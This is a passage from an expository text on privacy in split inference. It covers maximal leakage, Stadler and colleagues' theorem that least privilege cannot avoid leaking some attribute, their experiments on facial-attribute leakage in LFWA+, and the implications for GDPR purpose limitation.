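Maximal leakage is also an average, so it can be low even when a rare output reveals the whole input. Suppose the input is one of 1,024 equally likely values, and the device sends it in full one time in a thousand and a blank message otherwise. The formula gives log₂(1.024 + 0.999), or about 1 bit, although the full message reveals all 10 bits. *Privacy Mechanism Design based on Empirical Distributions* (2025) and *Dobrushin Coefficients of Private Mechanisms Beyond Local Differential Privacy* (2026) both make this criticism and use a *pointwise* version that Saeidian and colleagues introduced. It calculates the leakage separately for each output, and gives 10 bits for the full message.

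For an encoder that adds no noise, maximal leakage is the logarithm of the number of different outputs. A vector of 64 32-bit numbers could therefore leak up to 2,048 bits, and the most exposed attribute is the exact photograph. That figure would hardly help an engineer choose between two ordinary encoders. Maximal leakage is also hard to estimate from data when the encoder is random. Issa and colleagues show that the number of examples needed grows without limit as the rarest possible input gets rarer.

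### The theorem

Stadler and colleagues assume that every label has a positive probability for every input. This is plausible when labels are subjective, since people can disagree about whether almost any face is smiling or attractive. Under this assumption, they prove that features satisfying least privilege with parameter γ can't give an inference gain of more than γ about the task label. The same limit holds for the mutual information between the features and the label.

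Suppose a task has two equally common labels and the server must predict the label correctly 90% of the time. That is an inference gain of 0.85 bits, so γ must be at least 0.85. For some attribute, an observer who has both the features and the label must then be at least about 1.8 times as likely to guess correctly as one who has only the label.

The proof has four steps:

1. Once the observer knows the label, only inputs that could have that label matter. The leakage beyond the label therefore follows the formula for maximal leakage, with the maximum taken over those inputs alone, for whichever label gives the largest result.
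2. By assumption, every input could have every label. Knowing the label rules out no inputs, so the leakage beyond the label equals the ordinary maximal leakage from *x* to *z*.
3. The features are connected to the label only through the input, so their gain about the label can't exceed the maximal leakage either.
4. Least privilege limits that leakage to γ, and so it also limits the gain about the task label to γ.

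Perfect least privilege, with γ = 0, is therefore possible only if the maximal leakage is zero. The probability of each output must then be the same for every input, so the features are independent of the input and no more useful to the server than random numbers.

An encoder that satisfies local differential privacy with a budget of ε bits has a maximal leakage of at most ε, so it also satisfies least privilege with γ = ε. Stadler and colleagues conclude that least privilege can't serve as an alternative to differential privacy that sacrifices less task performance, as some researchers had hoped. Their proof doesn't establish this, because it shows only that both definitions put the same ceiling on the task gain, and an encoder may come closer to that ceiling under one than under the other. With a limit of 0.85 bits, least privilege allows the device to report its bit correctly 90% of the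 time, while differential privacy allows only 64%. Least privilege permits more accuracy here because it is a weaker guarantee, which covers average success and not every report.

### The attribute that has to leak

The theorem guarantees that some attribute leaks, but it may be one that nobody would want to know. Suppose the device sends its entire input, a single fair bit, and the label equals that bit except when an annotator makes a mistake, 1% of the time. The server's accuracy on the label rises from 50% to 99%, a gain of almost 1 bit of information, so the features must leak at least that much about something beyond the label.

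Suppose each user's private attribute is 100 if the annotator mislabeled them and a random number from 1 to 99 otherwise. An observer who knows only the label guesses this number correctly 1% of the time. An observer who also has the features can see whether the bit and the label disagree, and by guessing 100 when they do, is right 2% of the time. The chance of a correct guess has doubled, so the leak is 1 bit, even though the observer is still wrong 98% of the time and the number has no meaning.

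If the annotator made one mistake in a million, the observer's chance would rise from one in a million to two in a million, which is still a leak of 1 bit. If the annotator made no mistakes, the leak beyond the label would be zero. The device does the same thing in every case, and its users are hardly any safer when there are no mistakes. The measured leak drops from 1 bit to zero because the definition compares probabilities by their ratio, however small they are.

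That last case is the exception to the theorem. If the input determines the label, the device can send only the label, which reveals nothing else. However, a device that can compute the label doesn't need a server to do it. Engineers split a network because the device can't run all of it, so the exception offers little help in split inference.

Stadler and colleagues acknowledge both limits of the result. They suggest that a weaker definition might cover only attributes someone could feasibly identify, which would exclude many invented ones, but they leave the mathematics to later work. The newer results on perfect privacy described above don't fill this gap, because they all start from one attribute the designer has named. An encoder might hide race or illness and still violate least privilege, so only an experiment, not the theorem, can show whether it hides them.

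### Twelve facial attributes

Stadler and colleagues ran such experiments on the face photographs in LFWA+. They picked 12 attributes, including smiling, pale skin, gender and heavy makeup, and used each in turn as the task label and as the private attribute. The observer got 20% of the photographs as auxiliary data. The researchers trained a small convolutional network on most of the rest and took the features from its last layer.

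The researchers compared two observers. One knew only the true task label and guessed the most common attribute among people with that label. The other also had the features and used a random forest classifier, which combined the votes of 50 decision trees. They repeated every experiment five times and averaged the results.

For each of the 12 tasks, the observer learned more from the features about at least one other attribute than the server learned about the task. For instance, features trained to detect smiling made it easier to tell whether the person was White, and those trained to detect an oval face revealed a lot about gender.

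The researchers then used gradient reversal to censor the attribute that leaked most for each task. That attribute became harder to infer, but in every case another one still leaked more than the task gained. Sometimes censoring one attribute made another leak more, which the researchers call a "whack-a-mole" effect. A different censoring method, applied to census records with income as the task, left two of four attributes leaking more than the task gained.

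The experiments by Stadler and colleagues are more useful for what they add to the theorem than for confirming it. The paper presents them as confirmation, but the theorem is already proved. They show that ordinary attributes such as race and gender leak, not only artificial ones, and that protecting one attribute does not protect related ones. The theorem doesn't predict that leakage of a related attribute will increase, so only the experiments support that finding.

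The comparison with the task's own gain is less informative because it depends on how common the labels are. If 80% of the photographs share one task label, even a perfect server gains only log₂(1/0.8) = 0.32 bits. An attacker can gain up to 1 bit about an evenly split attribute, so the attacker's gain can exceed the server's even when the attribute isn't especially exposed. The largest of 11 noisy estimates will also tend to be too high, though averaging over five runs reduces this. But a better attacker than a random forest might have found more. The researchers censored only one attribute at a time, so the results don't show the effect of censoring all the sensitive ones together.

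### Purpose limitation and lists of attributes

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) includes a principle of *purpose limitation*, which lets organisations collect personal data only for "specified, explicit, and legitimate purposes" and bars further processing incompatible with those purposes. Stadler and colleagues note that an encoder with perfect least privilege would support this principle technically, because the server would learn only what the task label reveals. They stress that the server could still misuse that information if something sensitive can be inferred from the label. Their theorem shows that no such encoder exists for any useful task with uncertain labels.

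Collecting features instead of photographs therefore doesn't prove that a company can use them only for the stated purpose. The principle also covers what happens after collection, so features that leak private attributes don't necessarily breach it on their own. But the protection must then come from limits on the server's operator, such as how long it may keep the features and whether it may train other classifiers on them.

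Song and Shmatikov see a further problem with consent. The GDPR requires organisations to disclose their purposes and get users' agreement, but nobody can list everything a trained network has learned to recognise. They argue that learning therefore can't be a regulated purpose. Deleting the training data doesn't solve this, because someone can later adapt the network to a new task with a small amount of new data. They recommend that regulators control how organisations apply models and accept that the models may recognise sensitive attributes.

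The same reasoning counts against rules that list the attributes a model may not learn. Song and Shmatikov's gender classifiers revealed race even when all their training faces were of one race, so a ban on race labels in the training data would have made no difference. A ban on *inferring* race is easier to enforce, because an inspector can look for a race classifier trained on users' features. But such a ban still doesn't cover attributes that the legislators didn't think of.

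Rules about features can also miss leaks through the prediction itself. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* separates attribute inference from *prediction leakage*, in which the prediction gives away a correlated attribute. For example, an attractiveness rating would still hint at gender even if the features were perfectly private. Stadler and colleagues suggest that providers test how much the task label reveals about the most sensitive attributes and tell users the result. Providers could also report how much more the features reveal. Engineers can try to reduce this extra leakage, but users can avoid leakage from the prediction only by not requesting one.
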